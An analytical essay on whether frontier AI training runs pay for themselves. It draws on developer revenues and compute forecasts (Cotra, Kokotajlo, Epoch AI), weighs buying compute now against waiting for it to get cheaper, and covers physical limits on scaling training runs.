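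Anthropic's filing isn't enough to determine whether a run pays for itself, because the company treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't report how much goes to final training runs and how much to experiments. Gan (2026) draws on the filing in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, but calculates only that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. Gan also cites estimates that research and development fell from about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025.

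The best available estimate of the split between experiments and final runs is still Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024, which put final runs at about a tenth of R&D compute. At that ratio, Anthropic would have spent around $600 million on final runs in the first half of 2026. Sales must therefore cover the total R&D bill, which is about ten times the cost of the final runs.

The same ratio also makes the next tenfold step cheaper than it looks. If Anthropic made its final runs ten times as expensive and changed nothing else, its half-year compute bill would rise by about $5.3 billion, or 60%, and it would need about 50% more income after serving costs to cover the increase. Its revenue grew by nearly that much in the third quarter. Another tenfold step would add $53 billion and multiply the total bill almost fivefold. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the runs they prepare for, even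 the first step would multiply the whole R&D bill by ten.

Serving capacity also limits revenue. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, and in the first half of 2026 it took in about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on compute to serve paying customers. It could have moved chips from research to customers but largely chose not to. Gan infers that the company values a unit of compute in research more highly than the revenue it would earn from customers. If so, a training run costs Anthropic the sales it gives up, which may be several times the price of the chips.

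This cost would shrink as capacity grew. While customers are waiting at the current price, extra capacity sells at that price. Once nobody is waiting, the developer must cut prices to sell more, and the short-run estimates Gan cites suggest demand rises only slightly more than prices fall. Doubling sales of the same model would then bring in little extra money. A developer in that position needs a better model to keep growing, which is a fair objection to the claim that serving capacity is what matters.

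The third quarter gives some support to that reply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought growth had slowed because Anthropic's models had slipped in practical quality relative to its rivals' (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Users had disliked several versions of its Opus model, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentioned claims that customers use less in the summer. If he is right about quality, revenue depends on having a stronger model than competitors sell at the time. A tenfold increase in compute that every developer makes at once may therefore earn none of them much extra.

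### How long a model keeps earning

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to twelve months. If a model's earnings fade at the same rate, its lifetime income is its opening monthly income multiplied by the half-life in months and divided by ln 2, or 0.69. The model would earn 8.7 months of opening income in total with a six-month half-life and 17.3 months with a twelve-month one. To repay $1 billion, it would have to start at about $115 million a month after serving costs with the shorter half-life, or $58 million with the longer one.

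Altman's figures imply faster decay. He wrote that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, which is a half-life of 3.6 months. If use stayed constant, a model's lifetime income would equal only about five months of income at its opening rate. Altman expects lower prices to lead to much more use, so total spending on AI may keep rising. But the developer of last year's model benefits from that spending only if it still sells the cheapest or best version.

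Developers can reply that they keep customers for longer than they sell any one model. PitchBook argues that switching costs don't fade as benchmark leads do, because a business that has built its software around one company's models tends to stay when the next version arrives. One run therefore helps to sell the next, and E should include some of those later sales. The strength of this effect is uncertain. Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and that many customers could cut their spending at any time.

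Competitors can also catch up by buying a model's answers and training on them. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion for the first nine months. Mint says these customers probably include other AI laboratories training their models on Claude's answers. The sales count towards E, but each one may shorten the time during which the model earns revenue.

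Anthropic's margin on serving customers rose from 12% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 85% a year later. It should have fallen if competition were already passing most of the gains to users. Prices did fall. The company says that Opus 5.5 costs users about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that it preserved its margins because the new model is also cheaper to run.

The 85% is hard to interpret, though, because a company that can't meet demand has little reason to compete on price. Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support. Lower margins would weaken a private developer's case for a run much more than society's, because users would still benefit.

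Much of that hardware is already on order. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. To keep earning $1.72 per compute dollar, the company would need about $122 billion of revenue that year, 1.8 times its third-quarter rate. Its revenue has recently been growing much faster than that would require. Later years are harder. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If demand for its coding tools is close to saturation, the company could struggle to pay.

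Anthropic can cancel its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027, but Tom's Hardware found that it can't leave most of the other contracts unless the supplier fails to deliver. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June and expected its November share sales to bring in about $85 billion more. That would cover the $40 billion loss in the weak-generation example, but another tenfold step with the same proportional shortfall would lose $400 billion.

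## How much probability the next steps deserve

Unless ordinary sales cover a training run's whole cost, its expected payoff depends on someone's probability distribution over how much compute transformative AI requires. Daniel Kokotajlo thought Cotra's distribution put too little probability on the next increases in compute, and he proposed a thought experiment to make the disagreement explicit.

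### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) asks readers to imagine that in 2016 a "Compute Fairy" made every computer a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs) faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. A training run that used 10^23 FLOP in reality could then use 10^35, and researchers would have until the end of 2020 to see what they could build. Kokotajlo put the chance that someone would build transformative AI at 90%. Cotra's distribution implies a 50% chance, since its median is roughly 10^35 FLOP.

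He supported it with five projects that he thought people would try. One was a language model with 10^17 parameters, almost a million times as many as GPT-3, trained on the world's text, audio and video. That would use only part of the budget. Users would then write a library of functions for the model, such as splitting a question into smaller ones or searching the web, and developers would train it to combine these functions into a system resembling an office with many clerks. They could run 50,000 of these systems for 100 million function calls each, keep the best, and repeat this for 50,000 generations, for a total of about 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP. This total assumes one token per call, and one reader objected that real calls would need many more. At a thousand tokens per call, 10^35 FLOP is enough for about thirty generations.

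Another project, Crystal Nights, would evolve intelligent creatures on a simulated planet. Cotra had estimated that repeating evolution would take 10^41 FLOP, so the simulation would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo thought this was possible because evolution doesn't aim at intelligence. The designers could start with large-brained land animals, which might cut the compute needed by a factor of ten or a hundred. They could also reduce the energy that big brains need and feed creatures that solved puzzles, but he didn't estimate how much compute these shortcuts would save.

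Kokotajlo wrote that his reasoning led him to 99%, because he couldn't describe a plausible way for every project to fail, but that he had lowered this to 90% out of caution. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was unconvinced. He argued that engineers rarely make things much better than evolution has, and that reproducing something as resource-intensive as the brain could take more than twelve tenfold steps. One of the projects involved simulating a brain and adjusting it until it worked. Shah calculated that the same method would cost about $3 for a worm with 302 nerve cells, but he knew of nobody who had made it work.

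After more discussion, Kokotajlo listed some ways twelve tenfold steps in compute might not be enough. For instance, he gave the scaling laws about a 20% chance of breaking within six steps. Joe Carlsmith, who had written a report on the brain's computing power, put the chance of success at 65% within twelve steps and 25% within six, between Kokotajlo's estimates and Cotra's.

### What twelve steps imply about six

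In 2021, nobody was about to buy a trillion times more compute, and Kokotajlo expected at most about six tenfold increases in the near future. His argument therefore mattered to someone deciding how much to spend only if it also raised the probability of success within those six. He assumed that it did. If the probability below 10^35 rises from 50% to 80%, he multiplied every part of Cotra's curve below that point by 1.6. A 30% probability on her curve then becomes 48%, and her median date moves from about 2050 to about 2040.

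*Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, posted on the forum LessWrong, challenged this inference. Showing that a trillion dollars would be enough to make something is no reason to think a million would be. Kokotajlo had designed his projects for twelve tenfold increases in compute, so they were evidence about requirements near that level, not about much smaller ones.

Kokotajlo replied with an example about a bridge. Someone who knows little about construction might think a new bridge will need anywhere from a hundred to a billion tons of steel. They then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. They should rule out the higher figures and raise the probability of each remaining figure in proportion, so even a hundred tons becomes somewhat more probable. It would be odd to move all the probability from the higher figures to just below 450,000 tons.

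A commenter answered that this works only if the original odds were relative, meaning that the person knew only how the possibilities compared. In the commenter's example, a player flips two fair coins and scores 1 if the first is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second is heads, and 3 if both are tails, so the chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. The second coin turns out to be heads, which rules out a score of 3. Scores of 1 and 2 are now equally likely, because the second coin can't affect the first, whereas scaling up their original chances in proportion would give 67% and 33%. Someone who had heard only the three percentages would be right to scale up.

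Both situations can arise with compute. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to the first six tenfold steps, 30% to the next six and 50% to everything beyond. Kokotajlo's projects then persuade the forecaster that only 10% belongs beyond twelve steps:

| Basis of the original 20% | Steps 1 to 6 | Steps 7 to 12 | Beyond 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the argument | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| General ignorance (relative odds) | 36% | 54% | 10% |
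| An independent shortcut (absolute odds) | 20% | 70% | 10% |

The 20% in the last row is the chance that somebody finds a trick that makes learning much more efficient. Whether such a trick exists doesn't depend on what brute force could do with 10^35 FLOP, so all the freed probability goes to later steps. Over the first six steps, the average chance per step is 6% with relative odds and 3.3% with absolute odds, and the break-even cost differs by a factor of 1.8.

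Most people's beliefs are probably a mixture of the two. Most of the commenter's hope for the early steps rested on surprising combinations of methods, and a smaller part on plain scaling. The commenter expected the right adjustment to lie somewhere between a full upward adjustment and none, but didn't know where.

Kokotajlo had a better argument for the early steps. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that twelve steps are enough, but only 20% that six are, must put 60% on steps 7 to 12 and leave 20% for everything beyond. The probability then drops sharply at 10^35 FLOP, and nobody knows enough about AI to think that needing eleven steps is much more likely than needing thirteen. The commenter agreed that the case for twelve steps is almost as good for ten or eleven. Kokotajlo suggested that anyone at 80% for twelve steps should be at 50% or more for nine and at least 25% for six. He also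 admitted that his choice of twelve was some evidence against six, and that his calculations for Crystal Nights may show that a six-step version wouldn't work.

### Estimates from scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a method developed by Barnett and Besiroglu, bounds the compute requirement by how much text an expert must read to recognise a machine's work. The gap between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss is the average evidence each token gives the reader that a machine wrote the text. Under the 2022 scaling law, that gap is about 0.155 for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, so a perfect judge who wants odds of ten to one needs ln 10 / 0.155, or about 15 tokens. Human readers need far more. In a poll of Epoch AI's staff, the median guess was 53 times as many, or around 800 tokens.

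To pass as human over a longer text, the model needs a smaller loss. Epoch AI chose producing a scientific paper as the task, took 5,600 tokens as a typical length, and gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for what might be enough. Because these are upper bounds, it also moved every requirement two-sevenths of the way back towards 10^25 FLOP, measured in tenfold steps. With the guesses above, the requirements come out roughly as follows:

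| Length that must pass as human | Upper bound | After the downward adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 5,600 tokens (a typical paper) | 4 × 10^30 FLOP | 9 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 21,000 tokens (middle of the range) | 2 × 10^34 FLOP | 4 × 10^31 FLOP |
| 222,000 tokens | 9 × 10^40 FLOP | 3 × 10^36 FLOP |

In the Direct Approach, a text ten times as long needs about 6.5 more tenfold steps in compute before the adjustment, compared with one step for a tenfold longer horizon in Cotra's formula. The Direct Approach is thus more sensitive to how long a model must work without a detectable mistake, and it is just as sensitive to the human slowdown factor as to this length. Epoch AI's guesses for that factor run from about 10 at the 15th percentile to about 290 at the 85th, which moves the upper bound by more than nine steps. The scaling law is well measured,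 but the guesses for these two inputs leave the estimate with most of the uncertainty in Cotra's.

Epoch AI then lowered the probability of compute requirements that past training runs had already exceeded and combined the result with trends in spending, chips and algorithms. The model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI cautioned that this was an extrapolation and not its staff's considered opinion. When Hadshar replaced the spending and algorithm inputs with those from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the model still implied transformative AI by 2070, though the tournament's participants had given that less than a 20% chance. The participants evidently doubted the compute requirement or the method, as well as the spending.

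Matthew Barnett's personal estimate was more cautious than the default model. In the discussion of *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, he gave 10^40 FLOP as a reasonable hard limit and 10^30 to 10^35 as his central estimate, assuming 2022 algorithms. In 2023, in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, he narrowed this to a bell curve centred on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three tenfold steps. When a reader accused him of treating an upper bound as his best guess, Barnett replied that his curve was already a few tenfold steps below the bound.

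### Cotra's revisions

In 2022 Cotra shortened her timelines, moving her median from around 2050 to around 2040. She put the probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, including science. Her main reason for the change was that she now thought a model able to automate most of AI research would be enough, because it would speed up progress so much that the other abilities would soon follow.

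This lowered the requirement in two ways. A model that does one field's work can be smaller than one that does every field's. Programming also gives quick feedback, so the model can train on short tasks and may never need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. She had expected that ability to require long and expensive training. She therefore thought it more likely that something close to an ordinary language model of brain-like size would be enough. She also found that a dollar bought almost ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had estimated, which by itself makes every training run almost ten times cheaper than she had assumed.

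Her dates imply a rough chance of transformative AI for each tenfold increase in effective compute. If none appears by 2030, her figures imply a 24% chance that it arrives over the next six years. Under her 2020 assumptions about spending, chips and algorithms, effective compute grows by about 2.3 tenfold steps in that time, so the chance is around 11% per step. If algorithms improve threefold a year instead, effective compute grows by about 4.5 steps, and the chance is about 6% per step.

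In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), written after she joined METR, Cotra has since said that her mid-January predictions for software engineering already felt much too conservative. According to a forum summary of her January post on the same site, she had given a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research during 2026 and 5% to AI that outdoes top human experts. She made these forecasts by date, without a new distribution for how much compute is required.

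Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concluded that most of Cotra's 2020 premises had held up, including her faith in scaling, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. The date can be wrong even if most of the premises are right, because it depends on how fast the world moves through the distribution as well as on where the median lies. Ord cites a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, which halves compute requirements in under eight months, far faster than Cotra assumed.

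### Counting the steps already passed

Raw training compute grew from 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest 2025 run with a published estimate, a little over three tenfold steps. If algorithms improved threefold each year, five or six years of progress add another 2.4 to 2.9 steps. In effective compute, developers have passed about six of the twelve steps in Kokotajlo's thought experiment, or about four with Cotra's slower rate for algorithms.

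None of those runs has produced transformative AI by Cotra's definition, so the six steps drop out. For a simple comparison, spread each forecaster's probability evenly over the twelve steps. Cotra's 50% starts at 4.2% a step. After six failures it is

4.2 / (100 − 25) = 5.6%

Kokotajlo's 90% starts at 7.5% a step and rises to

7.5 / (100 − 45) = 13.6%

The even spread simplifies Cotra's curve. It fits Kokotajlo's view better, since he said the first six steps deserved about as much probability as the next six.

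The table adds estimates from Carlsmith and Barnett. Carlsmith's 40 percentage points for steps 7 to 12 are also spread evenly. Barnett's bell curve starts from the 2025 run, with its compute converted to the equivalent amount under 2023 algorithms. The table uses the prize and the first three runs from the worked example and holds the price of compute fixed.

| Forecaster | Next step | Second step | Third step | Success within three steps | Return on the $1 trillion run |
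|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | 5.6% | 5.9% | 6.3% | 17% | 0.63 |
| Carlsmith | 8.9% | 9.8% | 10.8% | 27% | 1.1 |
| Barnett | 6.3% | 9.8% | 14.0% | 27% | 1.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 13.6% | 15.8% | 18.8% | 41% | 1.9 |

Kokotajlo's break-even cost for the next run is $1.36 trillion, about 2.5 times Cotra's $556 billion. On a log scale, that gap is about two-fifths of a tenfold step in spending. All four forecasters would buy the $10 billion and $100 billion runs at a large expected profit, and none would buy a $10 trillion run. They disagree only about the $1 trillion run, which is near everyone's break-even cost. If the prize were ten times larger, they would disagree about the $10 trillion run instead.

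The chance of success over all six remaining steps differs much more, at 33% for Cotra and 82% for Kokotajlo. That gap matters a great deal to anyone preparing for transformative AI, but less to a spender, because the last step would cost a thousand trillion dollars if the price of compute stayed fixed. Over only the runs that each forecaster would pay for, the chance of success is 11% for Cotra (two runs) and 41% for Kokotajlo (three runs).

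Someone who began in 2020 undecided between these two forecasters would now favour Cotra only slightly, by 58 to 42, because six failures had a 75% chance of happening if Cotra was right and a 55% chance if Kokotajlo was. That person would give the next step a 9% chance of success. The exact number of steps passed makes little difference. If it were four instead of six, the chance for the next step would be 5.0% on Cotra's forecast and 10.7% on Kokotajlo's.

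The failures have partly settled the dispute over steps 1 to 6, though without helping either side much. A forecaster who accepted 80% for twelve steps but gave only 20% to the first six was being cautious in 2021. That left most of the probability on the later steps, so after six failures the same forecaster has 75% for the next six steps. Spread evenly, that is 12.5% for the next one, nearly the same as Kokotajlo's figure. For a forecaster who concentrates the probability close to 10^35 FLOP, however, the next few steps are still unlikely to succeed.

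The steps taken so far are also probably not all clean failures. In the thought experiment, every research group had a trillion times more compute and five years to experiment with it. Real developers have reached the sixth step with only a handful of runs, so a method that works at that scale may exist without anyone having tried it. Success could also take time to show. Barnett calculated that all the AI chips in the world in 2023 could run the equivalent of about 10 million workers at the brain's estimated speed, compared with a human workforce of around 3 billion, so even a model good enough to transform the economy could not have done so at once. The stock of chips has grown a great deal since, but if building and adoption take years, the most recent run or two can't yet count fully as failures.

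### Whether a FLOP threshold still helps

A requirement distribution assumes that a single training run produces transformative AI once it uses enough compute. That threshold was easier to define in 2020, before developers divided their compute among pre-training, RL and long reasoning, where tenfold increases differ in value. Cotra's lower bar also makes the threshold less clear, because a model that speeds up research may lead to transformative AI a few models later without being transformative itself.

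Many forecasters now start from task horizons, the length of work that a model can complete, and extend the trend. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* begins its explanation of why forecasts moved that year with AI companies' revenue and METR's chart of horizons, not with a new estimate of training compute. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a typical calculation. If horizons keep doubling every 170 days, in about four years models will complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, and automation might by then substantially speed up AI research. The forecast is low-confidence, partly because growth in compute will probably slow towards the end of that period.

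Horizons haven't replaced compute altogether because a trend over time lasts only as long as whatever drives it, and growing compute is one of the drivers. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo now leads, combines the two. Its original model used horizon measurements to set the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. The model thus kept a compute threshold, as Cotra did, but based it on measurements of actual models instead of biology.

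Anyone deciding what to spend needs some form of the threshold, because a trend line gives a date, not a chance of success per dollar. Converting one into the other takes a strong assumption. If spending keeps growing tenfold about every 2.6 years, horizons double 5.6 times per step, or grow about fiftyfold, and the four years to month-long tasks equal about one and a half steps. But new training methods also lengthened those horizons, and Redwood Research read GPT-5 as a sign that OpenAI expected little from more pre-training. A developer who spent ten times as much with today's methods could not count on a fiftyfold longer horizon.

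Taken at face value, the horizon trend would give the next step a much higher chance of success than any figure in the table. Suppose that transformative AI needs a horizon somewhere between one working week and ten working years, with each doubling equally likely to be the one that suffices. That range spans nine doublings, which would take about 1.6 tenfold steps in spending at the recent pace. A developer whose models could just manage a week's work would then have a 63% chance of success on the next step. The figure is so high because it depends on the assumptions that the whole trend comes from spending and that success on well-defined test tasks carries over to the economy. For someone who believed both, the break-even cost would be about eleven times Cotra's, which justifies roughly one more tenfold step in spending than her distribution does.

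## Paying for a step now or waiting until it is cheaper

The break-even costs so far assume that the alternative to buying a tenfold step is never having it. But a developer who turns down a $100 billion run today can usually get the same effective compute a few years later for much less, because chips and algorithms keep improving. Paying the higher price mostly buys earlier access, and the value of that depends on how fast the price falls and who else might capture the payoff in the meantime.

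### How fast the price falls

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year, with a range of 1.25 to 1.47. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, with a range of two to six. Together the central figures give about a fourfold yearly gain in effective compute per dollar. A developer who never raises its budget therefore reaches the next tenfold step in effective compute after

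ln 10 / ln 4 = 1.7 years

The figure for algorithms is by far the less certain of the two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common capability scale and separates the effect of training compute from that of better algorithms. Ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. A year of better algorithms adds about 0.30 units at fixed compute, about as much as using six times the compute. But estimates from three families of models range from no yearly gain to a fiftyfold gain. For models with the best algorithms of their time, the central estimate is ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

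A spender who waits also relies on algorithms improving over time, regardless of what anyone spends. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run: the better balance of parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, and the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the basis of today's language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

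If most algorithmic gains appear only at larger scale, a developer on a fixed budget misses many of them. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so applying the conclusion to large runs is an extrapolation, and the period covered ends before the reasoning methods of 2024. If a fixed budget captures only half of the yearly progress in algorithms, measured on a log scale, effective compute per dollar grows 2.3-fold a year and the wait for a tenfold step is 2.7 years.

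Chip prices may not fall either. In May 2026 Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In a shortage, chip owners can charge more, so they might keep the savings that a developer had waited for.

### What buying early is worth

Suppose the next step has a chance p of winning a prize V. A developer who buys it now expects p × V. One who waits T years expects the same prize later, which is worth p × V × e^(−rT) today, where r is the discount rate, the yearly return that money could earn elsewhere. Buying now gains the difference:

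p × V × (1 − e^(−rT))

With a 10% chance of a $10 trillion prize and a 10% annual discount rate, getting the prize 1.7 years sooner is worth about $150 billion. The break-even rule, which ignores the option of waiting, gave a value of $1 trillion.

The developer has to set this gain against the extra cost, which is nearly the whole price of the run. A run that costs $100 billion now will cost $10 billion in 1.7 years, or about $8.5 billion in today's money, so not waiting costs an extra $91.5 billion. For the first three runs of the worked example, the comparison looks like this:

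| Cost of the run today | Value if the alternative is never | Value of having it 1.7 years sooner | Extra cost of not waiting | Return on the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 trillion | $153 billion | $9 billion | 17 |
| $100 billion | $1.11 trillion | $170 billion | $92 billion | 1.9 |
| $1 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $191 billion | $915 billion | 0.21 |

The spender still buys the first two runs, but the $100 billion run now returns $1.90 per dollar instead of $11. The $1 trillion run, which barely broke even before, now loses four-fifths of the extra money.

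The discount rate matters less here than one might expect. At 10%, a $10 trillion prize is the same thing as $1 trillion a year for ever. At 3%, that income is worth $33 trillion, but a delay costs a smaller share of it, and buying early is worth $162 billion. At 15% the figure is $147 billion. The spender is roughly paying for a 10% chance of 1.7 years' income, whatever the discount rate. The wait matters much more:

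| Yearly gain in effective compute per dollar | Wait for a tenfold step | Value of buying now |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold (better chips only) | 7.7 years | $536 billion |
| 2.5-fold (low end of both Epoch AI ranges) | 2.5 years | $222 billion |
| 4-fold (Epoch AI's central figures) | 1.7 years | $153 billion |
| 8-fold (sixfold gain from algorithms) | 1.1 years | $104 billion |
| 12-fold (ninefold gain from algorithms) | 0.9 years | $88 billion |

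Cotton-Barratt argued that research nobody does now usually gets done later, so the benefit of doing it now is having the solution sooner. His exception was breaking a cipher to read a single message, where the techniques have no later use.

Cotton-Barratt also estimated the effect of an extra dollar when others are paying for most of the work. If a field spends R dollars a year, one more dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year. A developer who adds $10 billion to a field that spends $500 billion a year therefore brings the solution forward by about a week. If the solution is worth $1 trillion a year and is sure to come eventually, that week is worth about $20 billion. The extra money also saves others the last $10 billion they would have spent, a benefit that he thought would rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two. These estimates assume that others spend as planned,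 but he accepted that new work on a problem may attract money or crowd it out. Among AI developers, one firm's very large run would probably attract more spending.

Time may be worth far more than $150 billion to the world as a whole. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, concluded that reaching full or nearly full automation sooner could be worth "a substantial portion of global output". By the formula above, a 10% chance of reaching it 1.7 years sooner is worth about $9 trillion, counting only the world's labour pay, which the paper took to be $60 trillion a year, and leaving out faster growth. At that value, doing the $1 trillion run now instead of waiting returns about ten times the extra cost. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the spender has only a modest amount to gain, which is truer of a firm than of the world.

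### When a rival may get there first

A firm has a different reason to hurry. If a rival buys the same step during the wait and takes the whole prize, the firm that waited gets nothing. With q as the chance that this happens, buying now is worth

p × V × (1 − (1 − q) × e^(−rT))

When q is zero, this is the same $150 billion as before. It rises to $576 billion when q is 50%, and returns to the full $1 trillion when a rival is certain to buy the step.

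The chance q can be high even if everybody thinks the step is unlikely to succeed. The step has value only if it is large enough to work, and in that case any competent rival who buys it will probably win too. So q is the chance that a rival pays for the step, whatever that rival thinks of the odds. The $1 trillion run in the worked example breaks even once q reaches about 74%.

Few firms could afford a run of that size, however, and a rival that can't afford it is no threat. The fear of losing a race is therefore the strongest reason to hurry when several developers can fund the run. This reasoning also assumes that the winner keeps the gains. If a firm that waits can copy the result within a year, it loses about a year's income but saves most of the cost.

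The risk that a rival will succeed first doesn't make buying now more valuable to society. The world gets the same benefit at the same time whichever firm succeeds, so for the world, buying now is worth only the time saved. Two firms can therefore each have a sound reason to pay $500 billion immediately, even when the world gains very little from both of them hurrying.

### Why a run shouldn't last for years

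The same trade-off limits how long a single run should take. A developer with a fixed budget could start now and train for three years on today's chips, or start in two years and train for one year on better ones. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best starting date. If the run must end by a deadline D and starts at time S, each dollar buys

H × e^(gS) × (D − S)

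where H is the computing that a dollar's worth of chips does in a year at the outset and g is its rate of improvement. Starting later raises the middle term and lowers the last. The product is largest when D − S = 1/g, so the best length depends only on how fast things improve.

With chips improving at 28% a year (compounded continuously), the best length for a training run is 3.6 years. But a developer usually has to settle on its algorithms when the run starts, so waiting also gives it better algorithms. Sevilla and colleagues accounted for this with an older and slower estimate of progress in algorithms and got 1.2 years. In 2025 Epoch AI repeated the calculation with the threefold and 1.35-fold yearly gains, which make g about 1.4, and got 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14. A developer who trains for longer than about nine months can expect to get a worse result than one who spends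 the same money but starts later and finishes on the same day.

Companies can move a half-trained model onto new chips, as a reader of *The longest training run* suggested on the AI Alignment Forum. This removes the reason to wait for a bigger budget, because new money can buy new chips partway through, but not the reason to wait for better algorithms. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which chips are replaced during the run and the algorithms are fixed at the start. With their older growth rates, the longest run came to 10.2 months. The reader also suggested that developers would build on models they had already trained, which is harder to dismiss. Reinforcement learning does this, and a developer who can carry an old model forward loses less by having started early.

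Longer runs have been a fairly cheap way to increase training compute. The training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and longer runs have provided about a third of all growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects training time to reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from 2025 to 2029. After that, a developer who wants more compute has to buy more chips or better ones.

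### How many steps money can still buy

Forecasters have debated online a projection that follows the largest training systems in two-year steps. A training system is the whole cluster of chips, with its buildings and cables. The last two compute figures extend the earlier pace:

| Year | Largest training run | Cost of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | |
| 2024 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $4–5 billion |
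| 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | $22–35 billion |
| 2028 | 6 × 10^28 FLOP | $150 billion |
| 2030 | 8 × 10^29 FLOP | $900 billion |

Every two years, compute grows about 14-fold and cost about sixfold. If a system lasts four years and a run occupies it for six months, the run accounts for about an eighth of the system's cost. The $100 billion run in the worked example would therefore need a system costing around $800 billion, which the projection reaches only at the end of the decade.

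The early rows match the available data fairly well. The first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, which fits a system finished in 2024. Another Epoch AI study, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, found that since 2019 the speed of leading AI supercomputers had grown 2.5-fold a year while their cost had doubled each year. Combined with training times that grow 1.4-fold a year, this gives about 12 times the compute for four times the cost every two years. The projected growth in compute is close to this longer trend, but part of the growth comes from longer training runs, which are near their limit.

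The 2026 row is harder to confirm. It assumes 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a site in Abilene, Texas. The company building the site planned to expand it to 1.2 gigawatts by 2026, or about 2.7 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia's earlier H100 needed about 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the planned power is roughly consistent with the assumed number of chips. But the size of the site doesn't prove that one training run used all of it. OpenAI has confirmed using 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra, and hasn't said how many more it used. At the projection's output per chip, 100,000 chips would give about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a quarter of the figure in the table.

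Beyond 2026, physics and engineering start to matter as well as money. Chips training the same model must constantly exchange results. Each layer of the network has to wait for the layer before it, and each batch of training examples has to wait for the update from the previous batch. Developers can enlarge the batches, but past a certain size this hardly speeds up learning. As developers add more chips, the chips spend more of their time waiting.

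Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, simulated how far training runs can scale, since a direct test would take millions of chips. In a three-month run with most current technology, chips begin to sit idle above about 10^28 FLOP. The fastest specialised connections raise that threshold to about 10^30 FLOP, and above about 10^31 FLOP the run can't finish in three months. The researchers thought better hardware could add at most two tenfold steps, and that going further would take models with fewer, wider layers or methods that learn well from much larger batches.

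Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030, allowing runs of up to nine months. The electricity available to a single developer would support 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP, and the chip supply would support 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP. Communication delays would limit a run only at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP. Overall, it estimated that about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible, with chips costing around $200 billion for a three-month run.

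| Size of run | What happens there | Tenfold steps beyond the 2025 run of 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | Chips begin to sit idle | 1.3 |
| 2 × 10^29 FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate of what is feasible by 2030 | 2.6 |
| 10^30 FLOP | Even the fastest connections begin to slow the run | 3.3 |
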